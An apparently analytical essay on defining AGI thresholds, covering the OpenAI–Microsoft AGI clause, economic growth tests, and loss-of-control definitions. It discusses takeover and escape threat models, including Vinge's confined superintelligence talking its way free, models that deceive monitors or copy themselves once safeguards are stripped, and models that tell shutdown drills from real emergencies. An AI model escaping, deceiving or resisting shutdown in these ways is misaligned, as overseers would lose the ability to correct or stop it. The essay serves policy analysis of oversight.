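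Mann thinks the exact threshold doesn't matter much. He wants to mark a point after which he would expect massive effects on output and employment, though he expects them to take time because institutions change slowly. His test therefore uses a capability to forecast economic effects, much as Epoch's definition does. An evaluator could run it before release, which nobody can do with a growth test.

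### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft is the only economic trigger for AGI that anyone has tried, though it did not begin as an economic test. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, and OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", as Willison records. OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI (Fortune, 2025). Some Microsoft executives never wanted the clause and thought it "arbitrary and unenforceable", but Microsoft agreed to it because it was so far behind on AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Futurism summarises.

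The profit test came with a later agreement, in 2023. According to the press report that Willison quotes, the figure of about $100 billion was the maximum total profit to which OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. It therefore came from the investors' financial terms and had no obvious connection to intelligence or social change. It was also much smaller than the benchmark that Microsoft's chief executive later proposed. In a world economy of about $100 trillion, 10% growth would add $10 trillion in the first year, a hundred times the contract's figure, although that compares output with profit.

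Evidence from a 2026 trial in Oakland includes a similar sum. According to California Insider, a Microsoft memo from January 2023 put the company's target return at $92 billion on an investment of $13 billion, with the target rising from 2025 by 20% a year on top of inflation. The profit test may have followed this target, but that is only an inference. If it did, the threshold for AGI would have risen every year, whatever happened to the technology.

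OpenAI could use the possibility of declaring AGI to put pressure on Microsoft, which reportedly worried that OpenAI would do so prematurely. According to Futurism, OpenAI executives discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent that was better than an advanced human programmer, which would have been a claim about capability in only one profession.

The clause may also have discouraged OpenAI from saying what it meant by AGI. eDiscovery Today's *Definition of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) relays a WIRED story about an unpublished OpenAI paper, "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities". Unnamed sources told WIRED that specific claims in the paper could have complicated a later declaration of AGI. They also said that people inside the company cited the Microsoft partnership as one reason not to publish it yet. If so, attaching a large payment to the threshold gave OpenAI, the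 company best placed to define AGI, a reason to keep the definition vague.

The terms of October 2025 introduced the expert panel but also reduced the effect of a declaration. According to OpenAI's announcement, Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI. Microsoft could also pursue AGI itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration, its models would have to stay within limits on computing power. The announcement did not name the panel's members or give a standard for them to apply.

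Their verdict could still end revenue-sharing payments that came to about 20% of OpenAI's revenue, according to *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a Reuters commentary from early 2026.

On 27 February 2026, as OpenAI announced new investment from Amazon and others, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged (OpenAI 2026). Two months later the AGI clause was gone. The announcement of 27 April does not mention AGI, and Willison inferred the end of the clause from the wording about payments. According to The Decoder, Altman and Nadella negotiated the changes personally.

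The companies said they wanted flexibility, certainty and greater predictability. Altman had hinted at a more specific reason in February, when he told CNBC that OpenAI was no longer signing deals that stop at AGI because AGI was a "near-term thing", according to Reuters. The trigger had seemed remote in 2019 but was now a practical problem for a company preparing to sell shares.

But the April agreement also changed several other things. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, Microsoft stopped sharing revenue with OpenAI, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft were capped. OpenAI was also allowed to sell all its services through any cloud provider, and it already had deals with Amazon and Google (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). Either company may have given up its position on AGI in return for something else in the agreement. There is no public evidence that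 OpenAI was about to declare AGI in April, or that either company had concluded that AGI was impossible to define. Most of what is known about earlier motives comes from unnamed sources, some of whom may have had a stake in the outcome of the negotiations.

Amazon's agreement to invest a further $35 billion in OpenAI may have contained a second trigger. Amazon would have had to pay within five business days of a milestone being met, but the public filing redacts the milestone. GeekWire reports speculation that it was AGI and contrasts this with Altman's CNBC remark. Amazon had completed the investment by 31 July, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. This does not show whether the milestone was met, because the agreement also let Amazon invest the money early.

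Reuters compares the AGI clause to catastrophe bonds, in which investors take on the risk of a hurricane or a flood in exchange for payments. Vague early bonds led to bitter disputes, including a five-year legal fight over a hurricane in 2008. Newer bonds rely on events that are easy to observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. By this standard the profit test was badly designed, because actual profits in audited accounts would have been much easier to verify than the ability to earn them. A growth figure would have had the advantage that neither company compiles it, but neither could have counted on seeing 10% growth before the contract ended.

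The clause's failure is weak evidence against economic thresholds in general. OpenAI and Microsoft had opposing financial interests in whether the threshold was met, and at first OpenAI alone could declare that it had been. A government that used published statistics to decide when to expand unemployment insurance would face neither problem.

### Effects that arrive late or not at all

A more general objection is that economic figures describe what has already happened, so a faster transformation would be further along before anyone could confirm it. Suppose AI raised world growth to 30% a year on 1 January and statisticians published that year's figure 15 months later. The economy would already be almost 40% larger, compared with less than 4% larger at 3% growth.

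Growth may also lag years behind the technology. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that general-purpose technologies such as electricity often raise productivity only after many complementary innovations. Nadella expects something similar inside companies, where he thinks the real difficulty is changing how people work. As an analogy, he recalls that before email and spreadsheets, multinationals put together forecasts by fax and interoffice memo.

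Law can delay the effects further or prevent them. Reuters questions whether anyone could measure a system's economic value if legal or ethical concerns slowed its use. If one country lets AI practise medicine and its neighbour does not, the same model could cross the threshold in one and not the other. Supporters can accept this, because patients and doctors in the two countries would be living with different effects. This result makes sense for a health ministry, but not for an authority worried about what thieves could do with a stolen copy, because thieves would ignore the licensing rules.

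Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argues that people could lose the chance to prevent a disaster while GDP still looks normal. Some supporters of the term "transformative AI" accept that effects can become unavoidable before they become visible. Muehlhauser explains that Open Philanthropy's forecast for 2036 meant that by then AI might have more or less "locked" in changes on the scale of the industrial revolution, which would not necessarily have happened yet. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also allow that radical change could come without smaller changes to warn of it.

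A definition can use potential effects instead of measured ones, as Karnofsky does for jobs and Mann does for hiring. This gives earlier warning but loses much of the advantage of measuring effects, because someone would have to test what the system can do and then predict how quickly firms would adopt it. The testing brings back the disputes over tasks and human comparisons.

Defenders of measured effects also reply that governments must answer to voters for effects whenever they arrive. A treasury that relies on taxing wages has to know if wages are falling, and it can't predict from a benchmark score how many people will claim benefits next year. Acting early can also waste money, since a government that retrained accountants as soon as a model passed the accountancy exams might find that most of them still had jobs. Some governments already use economic triggers for this kind of decision.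 In the United States, extended unemployment benefits become available when a state's unemployment rate passes a set level.

This reply is convincing for problems that money can largely repair afterwards. Unemployment benefits are still useful if they start a few months after the job losses. But the same delay would make a threshold useless for deciding whether a developer should release a model that could help cause an epidemic.

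### What a statistical authority would see

An authority using this definition would need frequent data on real output, on wages and employment by occupation, and on how many firms use AI and for what. It would have to fix the base year for any basket of jobs and decide in advance how to separate the effects of AI from those of recessions, trade or an ageing population. That would be difficult, since studies of AI's effect on employment already disagree. To get earlier warning, the authority could run hiring trials like Mann's in a sample of occupations.

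If the law also required change to be practically irreversible, the authority would have to measure dependence on AI. It could ask hospitals, banks and electricity companies to work without their AI systems for a day and record what failed. Growth statistics would not reveal this dependence, because two countries could have the same output and level of adoption while only one had kept enough trained staff to manage without AI.

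Even good data would miss a powerful system that a company used only for its own research, and a secret military system might appear only as a budget line. Mass surveillance could change how people live under a government while adding almost nothing to output, although Karnofsky's definition includes it. A growth threshold would also fail to detect an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, because the attack would reduce output and the authority would be watching for a rise.

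## The case for defining the threshold by loss of control

Economic growth and test scores can reach any level while people stay in charge of the AI behind them. People who define the threshold by loss of control think that staying in charge matters most, because people can deal with AI's other effects as long as somebody can direct, correct and stop it. This idea is older than the terms "AGI" and "transformative AI", and it entered these definitions through the concept of the singularity.

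### Control in definitions of the singularity

In 1951, Alan Turing considered keeping thinking machines "in a subservient position" by turning off the power at strategic moments, in a passage quoted in Wilks's *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019). In another passage from that year, which appears in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), he expected machines to outstrip people quickly and eventually "to take control". Turing predicted loss of control but did not propose it as a threshold.

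In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

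Good's definition uses capability alone, so a machine could meet it without being docile. Control determines only whether people would benefit from the machine. Good also assumed that people would have to learn from the machine how to control it, but a machine that was not docile could give them false instructions.

In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat points out that people who quote this passage often leave out the condition about docility. He also found a 1998 biographical note in which Good changed his mind about the opening claim of his 1965 paper, that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

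In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) treated superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. He stressed that people would have to discard their models of the future and would no longer be the dominant intelligence on Earth. He argued that a superhuman machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

Vinge described the change as "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", but being unable to predict something is different from being unable to control it. A chess player cannot predict the moves of a much stronger program but can switch it off, while people who live near a volcano cannot stop an eruption even if they have a good forecast of it. Vinge's singularity does not require AI, because he thought people might become superhumanly intelligent through biology or close links with computers. Some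 people might then keep control while everyone else lost it, and one of his reviewers warned of "a rather sinister elite".

Vinge also gave reasons to expect control to fail. He compared a confined superhuman machine to a person confined to a house, with limited access to the outside, by captors who think a million times more slowly. Ten years of thought for the prisoner would take about five minutes of the captors' time. Vinge had little doubt that within a few years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. This assumes that the captors act on the advice. If they ignored it, they would gain nothing from keeping him, so the argument shows how hard it is to confine a superhuman machine and also use it.

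The alternative is to build rules into the machine. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less capable than machines without them, and that competition would favour the more dangerous machines. On this argument, people could lose control even if they knew how to keep it, because somebody would decide that the rules made their machine too weak to compete.

Ray Kurzweil's definition does not require any loss of control. The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, describes the singularity as a period in which technological change is so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their technology and to "gain power over our fates". He expected growth to remain finite and to look like a rupture only to people who had not enhanced themselves. He called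 the period "neither utopian nor dystopian" and acknowledged that it would also increase people's power to act on their destructive inclinations. The chapter quotes Good's passage on the ultraintelligent machine but ends the quotation just before the condition about docility.

Encyclopedias now describe the singularity as technological growth that accelerates beyond human control, with unpredictable consequences for civilisation. This definition combines Vinge's two themes and would exclude the future Kurzweil hoped for, in which enhanced people direct the growth. In July 2026, Sam Altman and Elon Musk both said the singularity had arrived. Under the encyclopedia definition, that would mean technological growth was already beyond human control. But Altman described a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which is much closer to Kurzweil's definition.

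### The point of no return

"Beyond human control" is too vague for a forecast or a law because it doesn't specify who would lose control or what they would lose control of. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo proposed that forecasters predict a more specific threshold, the point of no return, which is the day people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could be the day a dangerous system is deployed or finishes training, or it could come years earlier if less advanced AI had already caused that loss.

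His argument against using economic growth instead is mainly about timing. Advances in AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but different advances might cause each, and each would follow after its own delay. Anyone who expects the two to happen at about the same time has to show that the AI abilities that cause them are closely related and that the delays are similar.

Price is one reason AI might cause a loss of control before it speeds up the whole economy. To speed up the economy, AI probably has to do many jobs more cheaply than people. Kokotajlo imagines a single very capable system that costs a million dollars a day to run. It would be too expensive to replace clerks, but a political faction with rich backers might be able to afford it as a strategist.

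Kokotajlo also draws on colonial history. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and he thinks this was already very hard for anyone else to reverse. Yet world output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and growth did not really pick up until about 1850. A large and lasting loss of control over one's future can therefore go more than a century without showing up in growth figures. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy, and one case cannot establish how often power shifts before output does.

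One objection is that the point of no return, unlike economic growth, can't be looked up. Kokotajlo replies that it is better to start with a definition that captures what matters and then try to make it precise. He thinks the market value of the leading AI projects would be a significantly better proxy than world output. Another objection is that AI has many more ways to be useful than to cause a disaster, so growth should speed up first. He answers that AI able to automate perhaps 30% of human tasks, which might be enough to accelerate growth, could well be able to cause at least one kind of disaster too.

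These replies work for a forecaster, who can put a probability on an event that nobody will be able to date exactly. They are less useful to a legislator, who needs to know on a particular day whether a duty applies.

The point of no return is also much broader than losing control of an AI system. Kokotajlo's companion post, *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, describes a superhuman system that is still safely confined. Its developers don't know how to make it share human aims, and rivals who don't believe in the danger are about to build and release their own. In another of his cases, AI that is good at little except persuasion has damaged public debate so badly that no government will take the risk seriously. In both cases, every shutdown command might still work, but people have lost the ability to agree to send it.

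It therefore matters who the "people" are. Kokotajlo dates the point of no return from the standpoint of "we AI risk reducers", but a public authority could not use a threshold that depends on the influence of one group of campaigners and researchers. It would have to ask whether legislatures, courts and regulators could still change how AI develops. Kokotajlo accepts that this ability might disappear gradually over several years, and that the decline may already have begun.

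### Limits that depend on control

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, starts from the kind of system he thinks people could not control. He is executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. He defines AGI as the overlap of high autonomy (acting independently), high generality (broad, adaptable abilities) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks), all at or above the level of the most capable people. A self-driving car falls short of this definition because it is autonomous but narrow, as does a chatbot that is general and intelligent but needs somebody to supervise each task.

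Aguirre expects a system that combines all three to have goals and abilities beyond people's own and to be "inherently uncontrollable". He reasons that people cannot control what they can neither understand nor predict. The chess program shows that this is too strong as a general rule, but the program stays under control because it is narrow and cannot act on anything outside the game, including its off switch. The example therefore still supports Aguirre's focus on the overlap.

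Aguirre's definition is a compromise between capability and control. The three properties belong to the system, so an evaluator could test for them, but he draws the line there because of loss of control. Autonomy connects the definition most directly to control. In a later chapter, *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, Aguirre describes "full" AGI as AI that does essentially all human cognitive tasks autonomously, without needing help or oversight, at or above the level of top experts. A system that knew everything but only answered questions would therefore not count.

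Aguirre proposes attaching several consequences to the overlap. Governments would track and cap the computing power used to train and run AI. Developers of systems in the overlap would face strict liability, paying for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, while more limited systems would have some protection from it. The most capable systems would also need extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone developed or deployed them. Aguirre wants companies to build "Tool AI" instead, which can be very capable as long as its controllability keeps pace. He accepts that Tool AI would carry risks, but describes them as ones "we can govern".

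The Future of Life Institute also organised a statement that makes control a condition for developing superintelligence. According to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the statement asks for a ban on development until scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports the work. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement on 22 October 2025, and more than 50,000 people had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

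The ban would therefore cover AI according to its capability, and when it ended would depend partly on control. The accompanying announcement defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Bloomberg's report sets a higher bar, describing it as AI "vastly more capable than humans". A system that narrowly beat the best person at 60% of cognitive tasks would meet the announcement's definition but not Bloomberg's.

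Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, denies that it is a ban in the usual sense. He points out that the developers themselves see a significant risk of human extinction, and in his view the statement would only require them to take adequate precautions. It would still work as a permanent ban if developers could not meet the requirement.

Microsoft wants to build superintelligence, but it also makes control a condition. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, has set up a team to build superintelligent systems that are subordinate and controllable, according to Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company published a draft code of conduct meant to keep humans in "meaningful control" of superintelligence.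 Suleyman told Reuters that the code was a constitution of sorts for the company's future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code gives Microsoft a standard for training and testing its models, but outsiders would need evidence beyond the rule itself that models will accept shutdown before they could treat that condition as met.

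### Correcting other mistakes

Aguirre, Microsoft and the people who signed the statement disagree about whether anyone should build superintelligence soon, but their positions all make sense only if control is worth more than most of the benefits AI might bring. The usual reason for valuing control this highly is that people can correct other mistakes while they keep it, whereas losing it takes away the means of correction. A government that sets the wrong tax on AI profits can change it in the next budget, a hospital can stop using a poor diagnostic model, and a developer can retrain a model that gives biased answers. Each of these corrections requires somebody who can still change the system or switch it off.

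Opponents can point to mistakes that control does not repair. If a model helps somebody start an epidemic, its developer can still shut it down, but that will not stop the epidemic. Delaying a more capable system can also do permanent harm, since a patient may die of a disease that the system would have cured. In 1965 Good thought that humanity might not survive without an ultraintelligent machine.

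Supporters can accept both points and still argue that loss of control is worse, because a society that has survived an epidemic can at least prevent the next one. This argument is convincing if the loss of control is lasting and affects important systems. It is much weaker if an agent ignores its operator for ten minutes, which does less damage than many ordinary software faults.

Control is also of little use for correcting mistakes if people depend on a system so heavily that they dare not stop it. The premise therefore supports treating control as necessary but not sufficient for correcting mistakes. This is a good reason to have a threshold based on control, but a much weaker reason to make it the only threshold.

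### Three readings of the threshold

Supporters of a control threshold define it in different ways. On the most literal definition, which can be called *lost control*, AI crosses the threshold when the people responsible for it can no longer direct, correct or stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a strict version, which also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. Kokotajlo's point of no return is much wider, because it concerns control over the future as well as over a system.

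On the *defeatable control* reading, AI crosses the threshold when it could escape or override human control if it tried, even if it never does. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) takes this approach. It lists loss of control among the abilities the company looks for in its most advanced models, alongside helping to build weapons and carrying out cyberattacks. It defines loss of control as a model's ability to undermine effective human control, for example by deception, so that nobody can reliably direct, modify or shut down the model once it is in use.

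Under the *unproven control* reading, AI crosses the threshold when nobody can show that control would hold. The October 2025 statement and Aguirre's demand for guarantees both take this form. The developer has to supply the evidence, so uncertainty counts against release. Under the other readings, uncertainty usually counts in favour of release, because somebody first has to show that a system has escaped or could escape.

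The readings give different answers in four test cases.

| Case | Lost control | Defeatable control | Unproven control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple program that spreads by itself | Crossed | Crossed, though it has no aims | Crossed |
| An obedient superintelligence that serves a tyrant | Not crossed | Probably crossed | Depends on the evidence that it will stay obedient |
| A capable model behind strong safeguards | Not crossed | Not crossed, if the safeguards are as strong as they seem | Crossed until somebody shows that they are |
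| The same model without the safeguards | Not crossed yet | Crossed | Crossed |

### A self-spreading program

Suppose a student releases a short program that copies itself between computers through a flaw in their email software. The program cannot learn or plan, but by the next morning it is on a million machines and the student cannot recall it.

A self-copying program that spreads beyond its author's control meets the loss-of-control threshold, which seems absurd if the threshold is supposed to mark the point at which AI becomes a different kind of thing. Programs have spread this way since the 1980s. A definition can exclude most of them by requiring the loss of control to be severe or lasting, because computer owners usually repair the flaw that let them spread and delete the copies. It can also require a minimum level of capability, but then it no longer depends on control alone.

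Setting the threshold at unproven control would create an even bigger problem, because it would cover most ordinary software. The student could not have shown that the program would stay under control, but most software makers have not shown this either, because nobody asks them to. An authority that did not want to license every program, including spreadsheets, would need another way to decide which systems require evidence. The obvious way is by capability, and the October 2025 statement does this by applying its condition only to superintelligence.

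The program still shows supporters of a control threshold that people can lose control of a system that would fail every test of general intelligence. An authority that watched only for AGI could therefore miss a fairly simple AI agent that had learned to copy itself.

### An obedient superintelligence

Suppose a dictator owns a superintelligence that does whatever he orders. It identifies his opponents from their messages, runs his police drones and drafts his laws. He can switch it off whenever he likes.

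The dictator has not lost control. The system would probably still count under defeatable control, even if it always obeyed him, because that reading concerns what it could do if it tried, and a superintelligence that runs the police could probably resist one man. But if the dictator's engineers could somehow show that it would always obey him, it would not count under unproven control. A threshold based on either actual loss of control or unproven control would then fail to cover one of the worst things that anybody could do with AI.

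This is a serious objection to the premise about correcting mistakes. Somebody is in control throughout, but the dictator's subjects cannot correct anything. Aguirre acknowledges the underlying problem. He expects superhuman AI to concentrate power in a few companies or governments, and thinks many risks would remain even if researchers could make AI reliably do what people want.

Supporters have two replies. The first is that a control threshold does not have to cover every evil, since laws against tyranny and the misuse of AI can deal with dictators. This is reasonable in a country with working courts but does not help much in a dictatorship. The second is that the threshold can specify who must have control. The October 2025 statement partly does this by requiring public support as well as scientific agreement, so a dictator's private project would not qualify even if it were perfectly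 controllable. Microsoft's aim, which Digital Watch describes as keeping people "at the top of the food chain", does not specify which people.

Defining the threshold as the loss of legitimate control would cover the case of a dictator who controls the AI, but it would also turn a technical question into a political one. Engineers can test whether a shutdown command works, but not whether the person giving it has the right to do so, and governments that accuse each other of tyranny would not agree on who has that right.

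### One model with and without safeguards

The last two cases involve the same model, which can find flaws in software, deceive its users and copy itself to other machines. Its developer runs it on isolated computers. It has no access to the files that store its parameters, a separate team reviews its actions, and either of two engineers can cut the power. A thief then copies the model and runs it on rented machines without any of these safeguards.

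At first, the thief may be in control of the model, which may do exactly as it is told. A threshold based on lost control would then give no warning on the day of the theft. A threshold based on defeatable control would give one, because the model can now do things that its former surroundings prevented. This is an advantage over a pure capability threshold, under which the model would have the same status before and after the theft.

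But this sensitivity also makes the threshold unstable. The model can cross it within minutes and cross back if police seize the rented machines. An authority could avoid this by judging every model as if it had no safeguards. Both versions would then count, which is sensible if theft is likely. But the threshold would become a capability threshold for a few dangerous skills, and developers would have less reason to build good safeguards, since these would no longer affect the result.

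The safeguarded model also illustrates a problem with setting the threshold at unproven control. The model might be safe, but it would count as over the threshold until its developer produced convincing evidence. A committee could then change the model's status by accepting a report, even though neither the model nor its safeguards had changed. Critics can fairly object that this reading measures how much people know about AI rather than what AI is like.

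Supporters can reply that regulators treat new medicines and aircraft in the same way. A company cannot sell a drug just because nobody has shown that it is dangerous. The comparison is only partly right, because a drug company can run small trials before it applies for approval. A strict ban on developing superintelligence would prevent anyone from building the system that scientists most need to study. The evidence would have to come from theory and weaker systems, and scientists would have to agree that it still applied to a much more capable one.

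Showing that a shutdown procedure is reliable also takes many drills. If a procedure fails once in every 1,000 attempts, the chance that it works n times in a row is 0.999^n, which falls below 5% at about 3,000 attempts. An evaluator would therefore need roughly 3,000 drills without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in 1,000. This assumes that the drills are independent and resemble a real emergency, which may be false if a model can tell a drill from an emergency. No number of drills would provide a "guarantee", the word that the website for the essay *Keep the Future Human* uses for its condition. A workable law would have to accept a stated failure rate and confidence level instead.

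### Incidents, abilities and evidence

An authority that defined the threshold by loss of control would mainly monitor incidents. Developers and their customers would have to report failed shutdown commands, permissions they could not revoke and copies of the model running on unrecognised machines. The authority would need its own investigators, because a company might not want to admit losing control and might not know about every copy. It would also need a rule for when to close a case. If an engineer regained control after an hour, the incident might still deserve an investigation but be too brief to justify restricting the model.

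A threshold based on defeatable control would require the authority to examine the model and its safeguards together. Evaluators would test whether the model could deceive its monitors, copy itself or obtain new permissions. A separate team could act as a hostile model and try to get past the same safeguards. Both groups would have to repeat their tests whenever the developer changed the model, its tools or its safeguards. Security inspections would be just as important as the tests, because stealing the model can put it over the threshold without changing its abilities.

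To apply a threshold of unproven control, the authority would first need a list of systems capable enough to require evidence. Each developer would then submit its case that its system would stay under control, and independent reviewers would look for gaps. Approval would have to lapse when the system or its uses changed, because evidence about a model that answers questions in an office reveals little about the same model running a power station. Somebody would also have to decide which scientists count and how much agreement among them amounts to a broad consensus.

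A law that followed the October 2025 statement would have to measure public support as well. The Future of Life Institute's own poll shows how much the wording could matter. In that poll, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, summarised the results as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" (quoted by Hardin), although somebody could want regulation and still want their country to develop it first. An authority would have to set the question and the required level of support before it ran the poll.

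## The case against any single threshold

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think there is no point at which AI becomes a different kind of thing, whereas thresholds based on capability, economic effects or control all imply that there is. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they consider both transformative and "normal". They expect AI to change society over decades, as earlier technologies did, and think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

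They applied this view to AGI a few weeks later, in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They argue that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses no reason to change their plans and policymakers no reason to change safety rules.

### Why AGI would not be an event

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to be neither observable nor immediately important, unlike the atomic bomb, whose builders knew they had succeeded when it exploded and which soon changed the war and then world politics. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen called it AGI, while other people saw marginal improvements at best. Narayanan and Kapoor guess that people had different fields in mind. The same general abilities may be almost enough for a useful product in one field and far from enough in another.

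They find a flaw in each common kind of definition. Definitions that use benchmarks encourage developers to train for the benchmarks. Definitions that require human-like understanding need evidence about a model's internal workings, which is very hard to get. Definitions that refer to work, like the one in OpenAI's charter, describe the state of the world rather than the system. For example, they argue that society will not and should not let AI run large experiments on people, so AI cannot take over all of a medical researcher's job, however capable it becomes.

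Narayanan and Kapoor think no test can reproduce the messiness of real work, so testing a model on samples of paid work would not satisfy them. Their objection is a good reason to distrust a capability threshold as a forecast of economic effects. But an authority may want the threshold for another purpose, such as deciding which models to examine for their usefulness to attackers.

### Slow adoption

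Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from product development and adoption, and they expect each stage to have its own speed limit. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity statistics. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

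AI also improves more slowly at tasks where errors have serious consequences. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but took more than two decades because companies could expand their road tests only as fast as safety allowed.

By some measures, adoption is faster this time. Within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults had adopted generative AI, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the comparison ignores how many hours people spend using AI and how much more a computer cost.

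In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor saw no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, a finding that is harder to reconcile with more recent evidence. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is outrunning the ability to guard against the risks. Narayanan and Kapoor called the adoption rate a key metric, because regulators might intervene too late if it rose quickly. If *Load-Bearing* is right, then by that metric regulators should act now. But the paper recommends greater resilience, as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

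In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Their case on misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have been far better than people at finding software flaws, and they became core tools for defence. But Kapoor and Narayanan note that early internet worms temporarily upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and they think poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now.

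### AGI as a research goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* that researchers should not make AGI their goal. They think the shared term hides disagreement about what to build and makes political choices look technical. Vagueness also weakens the science, because nobody can refute a claim of progress towards something undefined. They list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do and its success with data it did not see in training. Two teams could therefore both report a "more general" model after making different improvements.

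They recommend more goals, more specific goals, and a wider range of people to choose them. They also consider the reply that researchers only need a better definition, and concede that *Levels of AGI* avoids some of the problems and that other definitions might too. But people often adopt AGI as a goal because they want a single vision for the field, which conflicts with pursuing many goals.

This does not settle whether AGI could serve as a legal threshold. A legal threshold can be useful without being a goal. The limit on blood alcohol for drivers, for example, is useful because the police can measure it with a breath test. The criticism that AGI is vague applies as much to a law as to a research programme, but the case for having many goals does not. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also accept that strong agreement on one goal can be crucial for collective action, as with climate change.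 A treaty on AI would be collective action of that kind.

### Control through many institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor's view of control depends on a distinction between capability and power. Capability is a system's capacity to solve specified tasks, and power is its ability to change its surroundings, which depends on what people let it do. They think Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conflates the two in his definition of "powerful AI", which includes proving theorems, a capability, as well as ordering materials and directing experiments, which somebody has to permit. Because people can withhold permission from a system of any capability, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a critical point in AI development after which humanity cannot stay in control.

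Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action, because that person would end up approving actions without checking them, or a less careful competitor would win. They prefer methods from older branches of engineering: audits, live monitoring, minimal permissions, reversible actions, and circuit breakers that stop a system when it passes a preset safety limit. Markets and regulators add further checks. The self-driving company Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively than its rival Waymo and had a worse safety record, and Narayanan and Kapoor think losing its licence was a big part of why it fell behind. They admit that such checks have worked badly for social media, where it is hard to trace a harm to a product and regulators have been slow.

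On this view, control comes in degrees. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system order drugs. Software blocks doses above a fixed limit, a pharmacist reviews the orders, and a nurse checks each dose against the patient's chart. If the hospital cuts the pharmacist's hours, it has less control, but it has not lost control and can hire another pharmacist.

The three checks give more protection if they fail independently. If each misses a tenth of dangerous orders, only one in 1,000 gets past all three when their failures are independent, but as many as one in ten could get through if the same flaw defeats them all. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly oppose a market with only a few AI models because one vulnerability could then affect every product that relies on the same model.

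### Automated research and the 2026 version

By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were describing advanced AI as a transformative technology and expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still expected the speed of human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects. This new emphasis appears in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), which also announced a research organisation called STABL.

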